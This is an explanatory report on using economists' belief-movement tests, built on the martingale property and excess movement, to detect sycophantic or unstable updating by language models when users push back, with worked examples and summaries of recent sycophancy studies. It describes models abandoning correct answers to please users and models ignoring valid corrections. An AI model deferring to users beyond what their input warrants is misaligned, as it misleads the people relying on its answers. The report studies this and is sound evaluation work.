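# Detecting sycophantic or unstable belief updating in language models through belief-movement tests

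## Sycophancy, confidence and Bayesian updating

Large language models often revise an answer when the user disagrees, sometimes for good reason and sometimes only to please the user. Belief-movement tests are statistical checks that may help distinguish the two. Economists devised them to judge whether people change their minds rationally, using only the probabilities a person reports over time, without needing to know the correct ones. A rational person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, end up more certain.

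Suppose a user asks a model whether Rome is further north than New York. The model answers yes with 90% confidence. The user replies "I don't think so" and gives no reason. The model then lowers its confidence that Rome is further north to 40%.

Rome does lie further north, by a little over a degree of latitude, so the revision led away from the truth. That doesn't settle whether the revision was an error, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging a revision by the support available when the model made it.

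The objection did provide some evidence that the answer was wrong, since users presumably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, if only because some of them have checked. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, hold that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often similar users object to correct answers and how often they object to incorrect ones, and a single exchange doesn't reveal either rate. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had the same problem when they studied models that become more committed to an opinion as they reason. In any one example, a justified update and a biased one can look alike.

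Pushback is a user message that disputes the model's answer, with or without a reason. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) uses a bare version, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Stronger versions name a rival answer or add an argument. SycEval, a benchmark audited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026), starts with a bare objection, then adds a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and finally a fake citation.

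From here on, sycophancy means shifting towards the user's view by more than that view is worth as evidence. Researchers don't quite agree on how much a bare opinion is worth. Shapira and colleagues treat it as weak information. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) accept that a patient who believes a doctor's diagnosis isn't pandering. But they chose propositions on which users are very unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and screened out prompts that contained new evidence, so they count any remaining tracking of the user's stance against the model. A drop from 90% to 88% would be a small fault by the *Pander Score* standard, but possibly correct if the user's opinion is weak information. The two standards would hardly differ on a drop to 40%, because weak information wouldn't justify so large a shift.

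### Bayes' rule in odds form

"More than it is worth" needs a unit of measurement, and Bayes' rule supplies one. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a proposition is true divided by the probability that it is false. A confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a message is if the proposition is true than if it is false. Then

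odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above one should raise belief in the claim, a ratio below one should lower it, and a ratio of one should leave it unchanged.

To apply this to the Rome example, suppose that users object to 30% of the model's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio of an objection is then 0.3 / 0.6, or one half. The odds that the answer is correct fall from 9 to 4.5, which lowers the probability from 90% to about 82%. The objection therefore justifies a drop of about 8 percentage points, but the model's confidence fell by 50.

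The rule can also be used in reverse, to calculate how strong the evidence must be to justify a given change in confidence. A drop from 90% to 40% takes the odds from 9 to 2/3, which divides them by 13.5. The model therefore responded as if the objection were 13.5 times as probable when its answer was wrong as when it was right. This would be justified if, for example, users objected to 5% of correct answers and 67.5% of wrong ones.

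For comparison, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calculates the chance that a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000 died during that year. The chance is about 0.9%, rising to 8.2% if the person was 75 or older, so that fact has a likelihood ratio of about ten. An unexplained "I don't think so" would have to be stronger evidence about Rome than old age is about death within the year. That might be true if a geography teacher said it, but it seems a lot to assume of an anonymous user.

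Applying Bayes' rule requires someone to supply the likelihood ratio. Shapira and colleagues point out that in ordinary conversation, neither the model's initial confidence nor the informativeness of the source is usually known. They therefore use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether an update is warranted, without assuming that models perform Bayesian calculations. A test that didn't need the likelihood ratio would be far easier to apply.

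### The martingale property

Such a test is possible because Bayesian beliefs obey a constraint, called the martingale property, whatever the likelihood ratios are. One's current belief must equal the average of one's future beliefs over everything one might learn next, weighted by how probable each possibility is.

The reason is that a change of mind you can foresee is one you should already have made. If you expect to be more confident tomorrow, on average, then whatever grounds that expectation is a reason to be more confident today. For two possible observations, E and not-E, the property follows from the ordinary rules of probability:

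P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not-E) × P(H given not-E).

The left side is the present belief in H. The right side is the average of the two beliefs one might hold after looking.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) give the example of two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%. After it, the probability is equally likely to be 50% or zero, which average to 25%.

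The Rome conversation works the same way. With a starting belief of 90% and the invented objection rates above, the probability of an objection is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 33%.

| What the user does next | Probability | Belief afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 33% | 81.8% | −8.2 |
| Doesn't object | 67% | 94.0% | +4.0 |

The weighted average of 81.8% and 94.0% is 90%, as it should be. The absence of an objection is also evidence, and raises the belief slightly. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, stresses that a probable small change in one direction has to balance an improbable large change in the other. His example of breaking this rule is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, where both fleeing and staying put counted as proof of guilt. If every possible observation would raise a belief, the belief should already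 have been higher.

Now suppose the model drops to 40% at every objection, and users still object in a third of conversations. To keep the average at 90%, its belief in the remaining conversations would have to be about 115%, which is impossible. Even if the model became completely certain whenever the user didn't object, the average could stay at 90% only if users objected in at most one conversation in six. An observer who knew only how often users object, and nothing about how well informed they are, could therefore conclude that something is wrong with these beliefs, but not what. The drops may be too large, or 90% may have been too high to begin with, in which case the drops partly correct it.

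The property excludes only drift that one could predict before knowing which message will come. A belief that falls every time a user objects does not violate it, since an objection is evidence and should have a consistent effect. An experimenter who scripts an objection into every conversation can foresee the fall, but a Bayesian in the model's place could not, because it would not know the script.

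The data for checking any of this is a belief stream, the sequence of probabilities a model gives to one fixed proposition over successive turns. In the Rome conversation, the stream is 90%, 40%. The proposition has to stay fixed because the model's preferred answer can change. After the objection, that answer is New York, at 60%, so a log of "confidence in the current answer" would read 90%, 60% and omit the switch from Rome to New York.

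Augenblick and Rabin illustrate a longer stream with an invented voter, Abigail, whose belief that the Republicans will win an election goes from 35% to 54%, 78% and then 44% as news comes in. They derive a test from the martingale property that compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls, instead of having an expert judge how Abigail should have responded to each piece of news.

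### What "belief" means

Atwell and colleagues use "belief" as economists do, to mean a probability estimate about the world. They treat the probabilities they elicit from a language model as its beliefs, and call them "behavioral commitments" without assuming that the numbers correspond to anything inside the model. If a model reports 70%, receives only the user's opinion and then reports 95%, it has multiplied its odds by about eight, and they count that as sycophancy in its observable outputs. They focus on outputs because, they argue, a model whose visible probabilities don't follow Bayes' rule can't support decisions well, however orderly its internal representations may be.

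Here too, "belief" means a probability that the model expresses or that its outputs imply. Atwell and colleagues ask the model for a percentage, while Yao and colleagues read off the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters of a multiple-choice question. He and colleagues have a second model judge how much confidence a piece of text expresses. Botas and colleagues also use a second model, but ask it what a risk-neutral speaker of the text would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if the claim is true.

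Botas and colleagues warn that the number a model states on request can differ from the confidence it conveys in ordinary prose. After an objection, a model might put the probability that Rome is further north at 40%, yet later give advice that assumes Rome is further north. In this report's terms, that model has two belief streams, and a test result for one does not necessarily apply to the other.

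### What a count of changed answers leaves out

Most studies of pushback count how often the model changes its answer and don't record probabilities. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes the few studies of longer conversations as reducing behaviour to "flip-or-hold", which groups very different responses together.

Counting flips misses deference that stops short of a full reversal. Botas and colleagues give the example of an employee who has met the clients and is nearly certain that a deal will fail, while her boss is convinced it will close. She tells him that things might not work out but there is still hope. A flip count would record nothing because she hasn't endorsed his view, yet she has plainly deferred to it.

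Yao and colleagues define the gap as the model's initial lead for its own answer over the suggested one, measured as the logarithm of the odds between the two, and the push as the amount by which a suggestion shrinks that lead. The answer can flip to the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, one with 90% confidence and the other with 60%, and the same objection divides each model's odds by three. The first drops to 75% and keeps its answer, while the second drops to 33% and flips. Both gave the objection the same weight, but counting flips would label the first steadfast and the second sycophantic. A model can therefore look more resistant than its predecessor simply because it was more confident at the start.

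Language models sample their words from a probability distribution, so evaluations that record only the most probable reply, as some do, can also miss a shift. Gupta and colleagues note that if a model gives in to the user on 20% of samples, its most probable reply is still to keep its original answer, so the evaluation measures a rate of zero.

The opposite fault is to count justified changes as failures. SycEval labels a change from a wrong answer to the right one "progressive sycophancy", so a model that accepts a sound correction adds to the total. In *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025), a model from the Claude Haiku line faced repeated challenges. By the fourth turn, it had changed initially wrong answers up to 50% of the time and initially right ones about 10% of the time. A single change rate combines the two. Abandoning a wrong answer is hard to call a failure, even though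 not all of these changes were corrections, since the questions had up to ten options and the model could switch from one wrong answer to another.

Scoring the final answers for accuracy doesn't fix this. Scoring requires a known right answer, which moral questions and forecasts of unsettled events lack. And as the Rome case showed, the outcome is poor evidence of whether the update was warranted.

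A flip count also can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness. Shapira and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave in to users much less often than Claude Sonnet 5, but was also much less likely to accept a correction from a credible source. The same model can also be both too easily swayed and too stubborn. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports that models gave opposing advice more weight than a Bayesian would, yet clung to an earlier answer when they could see that they had given it. An analysis of a belief stream should therefore test both whether models move too much when users object and whether they move too little when evidence arrives.

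## The rule that belief movement should match the fall in uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that the average movement of a Bayesian's beliefs equals the average fall in her uncertainty. If movement minus the fall in uncertainty is positive on average, beliefs move too much for the certainty gained, and if it is negative, they move too little. The paper was published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but the cutoffs, simulations and data below come from its 2019 working version.

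### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Let p be the belief before a message arrives and p′ the belief after it. The movement in that step is the squared change, (p′ − p)², and the movement of a belief stream is the sum over its steps. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and zero when p is 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the uncertainty at the start of the stream minus the uncertainty at the end. Excess movement is movement minus uncertainty reduction.

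Movement depends on every step, while uncertainty reduction depends only on the first and last beliefs. A stream that goes from 90% to 40% and back to 90% has a movement of 0.5 and an uncertainty reduction of zero.

In the Rome conversation, the model's drop from 90% to 40% is a movement of 0.25. Its uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.24, so the uncertainty reduction is −0.15 and the excess movement is 0.25 − (−0.15) = 0.40.

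A Bayesian sometimes does this too, though on a smaller scale. Suppose again that users object to 30% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and that the Bayesian starts out 90% confident that its answer is correct.

| What the user does next | Probability | Belief afterwards | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 33% | 81.8% | 0.0067 | −0.0588 | 0.0655 |
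| Doesn't object | 67% | 94.0% | 0.0016 | 0.0339 | −0.0322 |
| Average | | 90% | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0 |

An objection makes the Bayesian less certain, so her excess movement in that conversation is positive. In conversations without an objection, she gains a little certainty with hardly any movement, so her excess movement is negative. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is zero.

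### Why the two balance

The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Excess movement in one step is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)].

Multiplying this out produces a p′² from the first term and a −p′² from the last, which cancel. What remains is 2p² − 2pp′ − p + p′, or

(2p − 1)(p − p′).

Before the message arrives, p is known, so 2p − 1 is fixed and only p′ is uncertain. By the martingale property, the average of p′ is p, so p − p′ averages zero, and so does its product with 2p − 1. This is true at every step, whatever the current belief, so the sum of these products over any stretch of the stream also averages zero.

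The proof doesn't use the likelihood ratios, but it assumes that the messages arrive about as often as the Bayesian expects. A person who reasons perfectly from a badly mistaken starting belief can therefore fail the test.

In the formula, 2p − 1 is positive when the belief is above one half, so a fall in belief counts as positive excess movement and a rise as negative. Below one half, the signs reverse. Augenblick and Rabin therefore interpret average excess movement as a measure of the tendency of beliefs to return to one half, the point of greatest uncertainty. A model that starts at 90% and on average drifts downwards has positive excess movement, as does one that starts at 20% and on average drifts upwards. A model whose beliefs tend to drift towards whichever answer it already favours has negative excess movement.

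Each point of drift affects excess movement more when the starting belief is further from one half. When the model starts at exactly 50%, 2p − 1 is zero, so excess movement in the first step is zero wherever the belief goes, and that step provides no information for the test.

### Two coins

The earlier example of two fair coins shows the balance over a whole stream. The proposition that both coins land heads starts with a probability of 1/4 and an uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16.

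| Tosses | Belief stream | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so average movement is 12/16 divided by four, or 3/16. That equals the initial uncertainty because no uncertainty remains after the second toss.

The expected movement of any stream that ends in certainty also equals its initial uncertainty, however the information arrives. If someone tosses both coins under a cloth and then reveals them together, the belief jumps from 25% to 100% a quarter of the time and falls to zero otherwise. The movements are 9/16 and 1/16, and their average is again 3/16. Revealing the information all at once makes the jumps rarer and larger but doesn't change the average movement.

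Most conversations stop before anyone knows the answer for sure. The rule still holds, but average movement should then equal the initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains at the end. Augenblick and Rabin give an example that amounts to hearing two independent witnesses, each right three times in four, about a question where the belief starts at 50%. The witnesses agree with probability 5/8, and the belief goes to 75% and then 90% (or to 25% and then 10%). Movement is then 0.085, and uncertainty falls by 0.16. They disagree with probability 3/8, and the belief returns to 50%, so movement is 0.125 and uncertainty ends where it started. Movement and the fall in uncertainty both average 0.10.

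### What one conversation can show

Suppose the Rome conversation goes on. The model's confidence that Rome is further north has fallen from 90% to 40%. It rises to 85% when the user wavers, then drops to 30% when the user objects again. The belief stream is 0.9, 0.4, 0.85, 0.3.

The three changes in belief are −0.5, 0.45 and −0.55. Their squares, 0.25, 0.2025 and 0.3025, add up to a movement of 0.755. Uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.21, so the uncertainty reduction is −0.12 and excess movement is 0.755 − (−0.12) = 0.875. The step-by-step formula gives the same result: 0.40 + 0.09 + 0.385 = 0.875.

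A Bayesian who starts at 90% has an expected movement of at most 0.09 over the whole conversation, because that is all the uncertainty there is to remove. The model's movement was more than eight times that. This is a reason for concern but not proof of a problem, because expected movement is an average, and a Bayesian can sometimes exceed it by a lot.

Markov's inequality limits how often a Bayesian's beliefs can move this much. If a quantity is never negative and averages at most 0.09, it can reach 0.755 in at most 0.09/0.755 of cases, or about 12%, because any more would pull the average above 0.09. That limit is higher than the usual 5% threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, so one such conversation isn't enough to call the model irrational.

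Knowing that Rome is further north helps a little, because an analyst can then add a final belief of 100% to the stream. The jump from 30% to 100% brings total movement to 1.245 and lowers the limit to about 7%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the individual swings gives a tighter but misleading figure. Under the martingale property, a Bayesian falls from 90% to 40% or lower at most one time in six, then climbs back to 85% at most 47% of the time, then drops to 30% at most 21% of the time, so the chance of all three is less than 2%. But nobody would have chosen those three thresholds before reading the conversation, and almost any eventful stream looks improbable when someone designs the test around it afterwards. Total movement avoids this problem because it is the same measure for every stream.

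The 12% limit also applies only to a conversation that someone picked before seeing how it went. If a user has a hundred conversations that start at 90% and posts the most erratic one, a movement of 0.755 is unremarkable, because up to twelve of the hundred could show that much movement even if the model were a perfect Bayesian.

#### Cutoffs for a single stream

If a belief starts at one half, its initial uncertainty is 0.25, and Markov's inequality puts the 5% cutoff for total movement at 0.25/0.05, or 5. That cutoff is high, since a jump from 0% to 100% adds only 1.

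Augenblick and Rabin improve on this by showing that the variance of total movement is below u(3/2 − u), where u is the initial uncertainty. This limit means that movement can rarely be far above its average, which lowers the cutoff to 2.69. A more complicated argument lowers it to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is near 1.31. Older theorems about general martingales give a cutoff of 1,087 or higher because they don't use the constraint that probabilities stay between zero and one.

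All of these cutoffs allow for the most erratic evidence a Bayesian could meet. Ordinary evidence produces much less movement. With a long run of signals that are each right three times in four, movement exceeds about 0.65 in only 5% of Bayesian streams and reaches 1.31 in 0.2%. An analyst who knew what sort of evidence the model was receiving could therefore use a far lower cutoff.

For a belief that starts at 90%, the variance argument gives a cutoff of 1.64 for total movement. Each swing of 50 percentage points adds 0.25, so the Rome model would have to make about seven such swings in one conversation to reach the cutoff.

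#### Why a single stream can't show too little movement

There is no corresponding lower cutoff. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. The risk is the same every day, and his chance of reaching election day without a gaffe is 50%. An observer starts out 50% confident that he will win and becomes slightly more confident after each day without a gaffe. If he never makes one, she ends up certain he has won, though her belief never changed much in a single day.

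With ten days to go, her total movement in that case is about 0.026. With a hundred days it is about 0.0026, and dividing the campaign into even shorter periods can make it as small as one likes. Yet her uncertainty still falls by the full 0.25. She is a perfect Bayesian, but half the time she would look like someone who became certain on almost no evidence.

The other half of cases restores the balance. In those, a gaffe sends her belief from somewhere between 50% and 100% straight to zero, and movement averages about one half. An analyst who sees only one quiet campaign can't tell whether the observer was allowing for gaffes. Similarly, a language model checking a long contract for a forbidden clause should become gradually more confident that the contract is clean as it reads each page without finding the clause. An analyst can't tell from one clean contract whether the model would have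 reacted to the clause.

Too little movement becomes detectable with enough streams. If 200 independent streams each start at one half and end in certainty, a Bayesian's combined movement should average 50 and will fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. With only 20 streams, there is an upper limit of 16.2 but no lower limit.

### Pooling many conversations

Worst-case limits use little of the information in a large dataset, so Augenblick and Rabin base their main test on averages. This test treats each step of each stream as one observation of excess movement. A Bayesian's excess movement averages zero at every step, so the test can pool steps from questions with different starting beliefs and kinds of evidence.

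Let X be the average excess movement over n steps, and s the standard deviation of excess movement across those steps. The test statistic is

Z = √n × X / s.

In a large enough sample of Bayesian streams, Z follows the standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±1.96 rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level. A positive Z means that beliefs moved too much, and a negative Z means that they moved too little.

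Z measures how strong the evidence of a fault is, but it is a poor measure of the fault's size. To measure size, Augenblick and Rabin divide average movement by average uncertainty reduction. This normalized ratio should be 1 for a Bayesian, and a ratio of 1.2 means 20% more movement than expected. The averages have to be taken before dividing, because uncertainty reduction in a single step can be close to zero or negative, which leaves the average of the separate ratios with no fixed value for a Bayesian.

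They apply both statistics to three sets of probabilities. The first comes from 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events. The second comes from Fangraphs, a baseball website whose algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. The third comes from sports bets on the prediction market Betfair, with the odds converted into probabilities.

| Source of the probabilities | Observations | Average excess movement | Normalized ratio | Z |
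|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 593,218 | 0.0137 | 1.20 | about 4 |
| Fangraphs algorithm | 926,083 | −0.00022 | 0.931 | −9.4 |
| Betfair odds | 7,422,530 | 0.00036 | 1.046 | 19.6 |

Betfair has by far the largest Z, but its ratio is the closest to 1. With over seven million observations, even a small departure from 1 is unmistakable. Much of Betfair's departure seems to come from tiny trades, since the ratio falls to 1.012 when trades below 1% of the average volume are excluded. The forecasters have the smallest Z and the ratio furthest from 1. A study of language models could easily produce the same mismatch between Z and the size of the departure, since it costs little to run another million conversations.

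Excess movement also seems to be a stable trait of individual forecasters. Among those who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. If language models are similarly consistent, excess movement could be used to compare them.

The ratio can mislead in conversations with pushback because it divides movement by the fall in uncertainty, and an objection often adds uncertainty. In the Rome stream of 0.9, 0.4, 0.85, 0.3, the ratio would be 0.755 divided by −0.12, or about −6, which has no useful interpretation. A small positive denominator can also mislead. When Augenblick and Rabin leave out the final step, in which the forecasters' events are settled, average excess movement falls from 0.0137 to 0.0098 but the ratio rises from 1.20 to 1.32. X is the safer measure where objections leave a model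 less certain on average.

Z assumes that the streams are independent. Forecasters who read the same news will revise their forecasts together, so Augenblick and Rabin adjust their standard errors for correlation between forecasts by the same person or about the same event. A thousand conversations with one model about Rome and New York need a similar adjustment, because they are closer to one observation than to a thousand. Random error in the reported probabilities is a separate problem because it raises X.

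An experimenter doesn't have to record the belief after every message. The rule holds between any two turns, so a Bayesian's expected excess movement is zero even if she reports her confidence only at the start and the end. But recording fewer beliefs loses some of the evidence against a non-Bayesian. If we record only the first and last beliefs in the Rome stream, 0.9 and 0.3, its excess movement falls from 0.875 to 0.48.

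#### Why the number of observations isn't enough

Z can be computed even when the sample is too small for the result to be reliable. For the three steps of the Rome stream, it is about 3.5. A normal distribution would produce a value that far from zero about once in 2,500 tries, but three steps are far too few for the normal distribution to apply, and a single conversation can't support a conclusion as strong as those odds suggest.

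The usual remedy of requiring a minimum number of observations fails in the politician example. Over a hundred quiet days, the observer makes a hundred small upward steps, none with positive excess movement, and Z is about −12.7. A researcher with those observations would be almost certain that the observer was underreacting, and she would reach that conclusion about a perfect Bayesian half the time. Adding more days would make the problem worse.

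The sample is missing the rare large drop that balances the small steps. Augenblick and Rabin conclude that the size of the changes must count as well as their number. A hundred moves give strong evidence about someone's reasoning if they are between 1% and 99%, but hardly any if they are between 49.9% and 50.1%. Their rule of thumb is to use the test only if total movement across all streams is at least 3. The hundred quiet days total 0.0026 and the Rome conversation totals 0.755, so neither qualifies.

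The figure of 3 comes from simulation. Augenblick and Rabin tried over 300,000 mixtures of steps that a Bayesian could take, drew 1,000 samples from each, and counted how often a test at the 5% level wrongly rejected Bayesian updating. The error rate stayed below 10% in 73% of the mixtures when they required a total movement of at least 0.5, and in 97% when they required at least 3. Stricter requirements seemed to bring little further improvement, and they describe the exact choice as arbitrary.

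An expected total movement above 3 doesn't guarantee an accurate test, either. In another of their simulations, Bayesians start at one half and receive signals that are each right 95% of the time. Thirty such streams have an expected total movement of about 7.5, more than twice the threshold, but the test wrongly rejected them 15% of the time. With a hundred streams, the error rate was the intended 5%. Most of these streams go almost straight to certainty, and a small sample can easily contain too few of the reversals that balance them. Language models that answer factual questions with 95% or 99% confidence may well produce similar data, so it seems wise to aim for an expected total movement well above 3.

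A model that responds sensibly needs a lot of data to reach a total movement of even 3. A Bayesian in the Rome example moves 0.0033 per exchange on average, so a study would need about 900 exchanges. A model that swings like the one in the longer Rome conversation would reach 3 in four conversations.

### Questions with more than two answers

Many tests of language models use multiple-choice questions. Each option can be treated as a yes-or-no proposition ("the answer is B"), so the rule applies to each option and therefore to their total. Total movement is the sum of squared changes in probability across all the options, and total uncertainty is the sum of their p(1 − p) values.

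Suppose a user asks a model which of Rome, New York, Madrid and Lisbon is furthest north. The model assigns 70% to Rome and 10% to each of the others. The user then suggests New York, and the model moves to 20% for Rome and 60% for New York and leaves the other two at 10%. Movement is 0.25 for Rome plus 0.25 for New York, or 0.50. Total uncertainty rises from 0.48 to 0.58, so the uncertainty reduction is −0.10 and excess movement is 0.60.

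An analyst who tracked only the belief in Rome would find an excess of 0.20, a third of the total. The model would also appear to have become more certain, because 20% is further from 50% than 70% is. The other 0.40 of the excess comes from New York's rise from 10% to 60%.

With two options, the sum in this version counts every change twice, once for each answer, so excess movement is double the yes-or-no figure (the normalized ratio stays the same). With more than two options, the point at which the test detects nothing is an even spread, such as 25% on each of four answers, instead of one half.

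In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the statistic to language models. They had models choose experiments in simulated searches for better proteins, molecules and catalysts. A second model read the first model's written reasoning and estimated the probability that the first model assigned to each option being part of the best candidate. It did this for each feature of the experiment, such as the choice of ligand, a molecule that binds to a metal catalyst. Average excess movement was positive at every step.

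Splitting beliefs up by feature loses any links between features, such as a temperature that works well only with a certain ligand. The martingale property still holds for each feature, so a Bayesian's excess movement would still average zero. Akke and colleagues use the letter Z for average excess movement, which Augenblick and Rabin call X, so a Z of 0.1 in Akke and colleagues' results means an average excess movement of 0.1, not a tenth of a standard error.

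### Why the changes are squared

If movement were measured by adding up the plain distances, so that a fall from 90% to 40% counted as 50 points, no limit on the total would hold for every Bayesian.

Suppose a Bayesian starts at 50%, and each piece of evidence is so weak that it moves her belief up or down by one percentage point, with equal probability. She takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%, so her belief moves a total of 2,500 percentage points on average. If each step is only a tenth of a point, she needs 250,000 steps on average, and the total rises to 25,000 points. Smaller steps can make the total as large as we like, even though she is a perfect Bayesian throughout.

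The squared steps, by contrast, add up to the initial uncertainty of 0.25 at either step size. A one-point step has a square of 0.0001, and 2,500 of them make 0.25. A step of a tenth of a point has a square of 0.000001, and 250,000 of them make the same total.

This is no coincidence. A Bayesian's successive changes are uncorrelated, because nobody can predict the next one from the earlier ones. When changes are uncorrelated, the average squared distance from start to finish equals the sum of the average squared steps, however many steps there are. A belief that starts at p and ends in certainty goes to 1 with probability p and to 0 with probability 1 − p. Its average squared distance is

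p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

When a Bayesian assigns probability p to a claim, p(1 − p) is the average squared distance between that belief and the truth, and each step of movement reduces it on average.

Augenblick and Rabin show that the rule also holds when uncertainty is defined as Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory, and movement as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive beliefs, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. This version gives more weight to changes near certainty, where squared changes can be tiny. For example, a drop from 99.9% to 99% makes the proposition ten times as likely to be false, but the squared change is less than 0.0001. Augenblick and Rabin chose squares because the formulas are simple and familiar to economists, and they don't claim that squares are best for every purpose.

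### Estimates of quantities

The test doesn't work on a model's successive estimates of a number, even though they look like a belief stream. For example, a user might ask how much profit a new company will make and push back on the model's answer.

Suppose an adviser expects a profit of $1 million. The next piece of news will raise her estimate to $2 million with 99% probability, and will otherwise reveal a disaster that lowers it to a loss of $98 million. These average to her current estimate of $1 million, as they should. From $2 million, the next piece of news will return her estimate to $1 million with 99% probability, and will otherwise reveal a windfall that raises it to $101 million, so the average again matches her current estimate. If this pattern continues, there is about a 60% chance that her estimate will switch between $1 million and $2 million fifty times in a row. Every change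 would be rational, even though she would look indecisive.

Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for estimates in general, any sequence can be made as probable as one likes by making the disasters and windfalls rarer and larger. No amount of back-and-forth in such estimates is therefore evidence of irrationality by itself. Probabilities are different because they must stay between 0% and 100%. A belief of 90% can rise by at most 10 points, so a rational belief at that level can't often fall by 50 points.

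If a model reports a variance with each numerical estimate, the average squared change in the estimate must equal the average fall in the variance. Without a reported variance, a weaker rule still holds if the quantity has a known minimum and maximum. Expected movement over the whole stream can be no more than the distance from the first estimate to the maximum, times its distance to the minimum. For an exam score between 0 and 100 with a first estimate of 90, the limit is 10 × 90, or 900 squared points. This is the same limit as 0.09 for a 90% belief, converted from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale.

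*How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applies the test to Americans' wage expectations. It uses a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks people up to three times, four months apart, about the best job offer they might receive. Their expected wage alone isn't enough for the test, because a wide enough spread of beliefs can justify any change in it. Brown and Chan estimate that spread from people's answers about how likely they think the offer is to fall in each of several ranges.

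The normalized ratio of average movement to average uncertainty reduction was 5.18, far above the forecasters' 1.20. Based on simulations, Brown and Chan think measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the high ratio. Some of it may arise because each survey asks about the next four months, so a person's successive answers concern different periods, and the job market may have changed in between. Brown and Chan left out people who had moved to another state, whose prospects had probably changed, but they couldn't remove every such change. The rule strictly applies only when the question stays the same, which is easier to ensure when testing a language model than when surveying people about the job market.

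## How overreaction and underreaction show up in the test

Average movement equals average uncertainty reduction for a Bayesian, so a gap between them is evidence of some error. To find out which errors produce which kind of gap, Augenblick and Rabin add two exponents to Bayes' rule:

odds after the message = (odds before the message)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

The exponent α is the weight on the prior belief, and β is the weight on the new message. If both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. An exponent of 2 counts evidence twice, as if an independent source had confirmed it, and an exponent of ½ gives it half the weight it should have.

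Changing one exponent at a time produces four biases: overreaction (β above 1), underreaction (β below 1), base-rate neglect (α below 1) and what Augenblick and Rabin call confirmation bias (α above 1). They use that name because people who read new evidence as favouring what they already think in effect exaggerate their prior belief.

All four patterns would be recognisable in a chat. An overreacting model treats an offhand "I don't think so" as though the user had looked up the answer. An underreacting model hardly changes its estimate when the user pastes in a document that settles the question. A model with base-rate neglect responds mainly to the latest message and gives little weight to most of the earlier ones. A model with confirmation bias forms a view early and then becomes surer of it, sometimes even while the user supplies evidence against it.

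### A single message

Suppose someone thinks a claim is 20% likely and consults a source that is right four times in five. Her starting odds are 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is 4 if the source supports the claim and 1/4 if it denies it. If 20% is the right starting belief, the source will support the claim 32% of the time. The table compares a Bayesian with people whose updates double or halve one exponent.

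| | Belief if the source supports | Belief if the source denies | Average belief | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 5.9% | 20% | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 80% | 1.5% | 26.6% | 0.138 | 0.098 | 0.040 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = ½) | 66.7% | 11.1% | 28.9% | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.053 |
| Underreaction (β = ½) | 33.3% | 11.1% | 18.2% | 0.011 | 0.022 | −0.011 |
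| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 20% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 0.023 | 0.098 | −0.075 |

Augenblick and Rabin give the beliefs in the first two columns, and the other figures follow from them.

Excess movement measures the tendency of beliefs to return to one half, so its sign depends on where the average belief ends up. Under base-rate neglect with α at ½, the person reasons as if her prior belief had been 33% instead of 20%, and then reads the source correctly. After a denial, her belief is closer to one half than it should be, and after support it is also too high, so her average belief drifts upwards. Under confirmation bias, her average belief drifts downwards. She reasons as if her prior had been 5.9%, so support that should have raised her belief to 50% leaves it at 20%.

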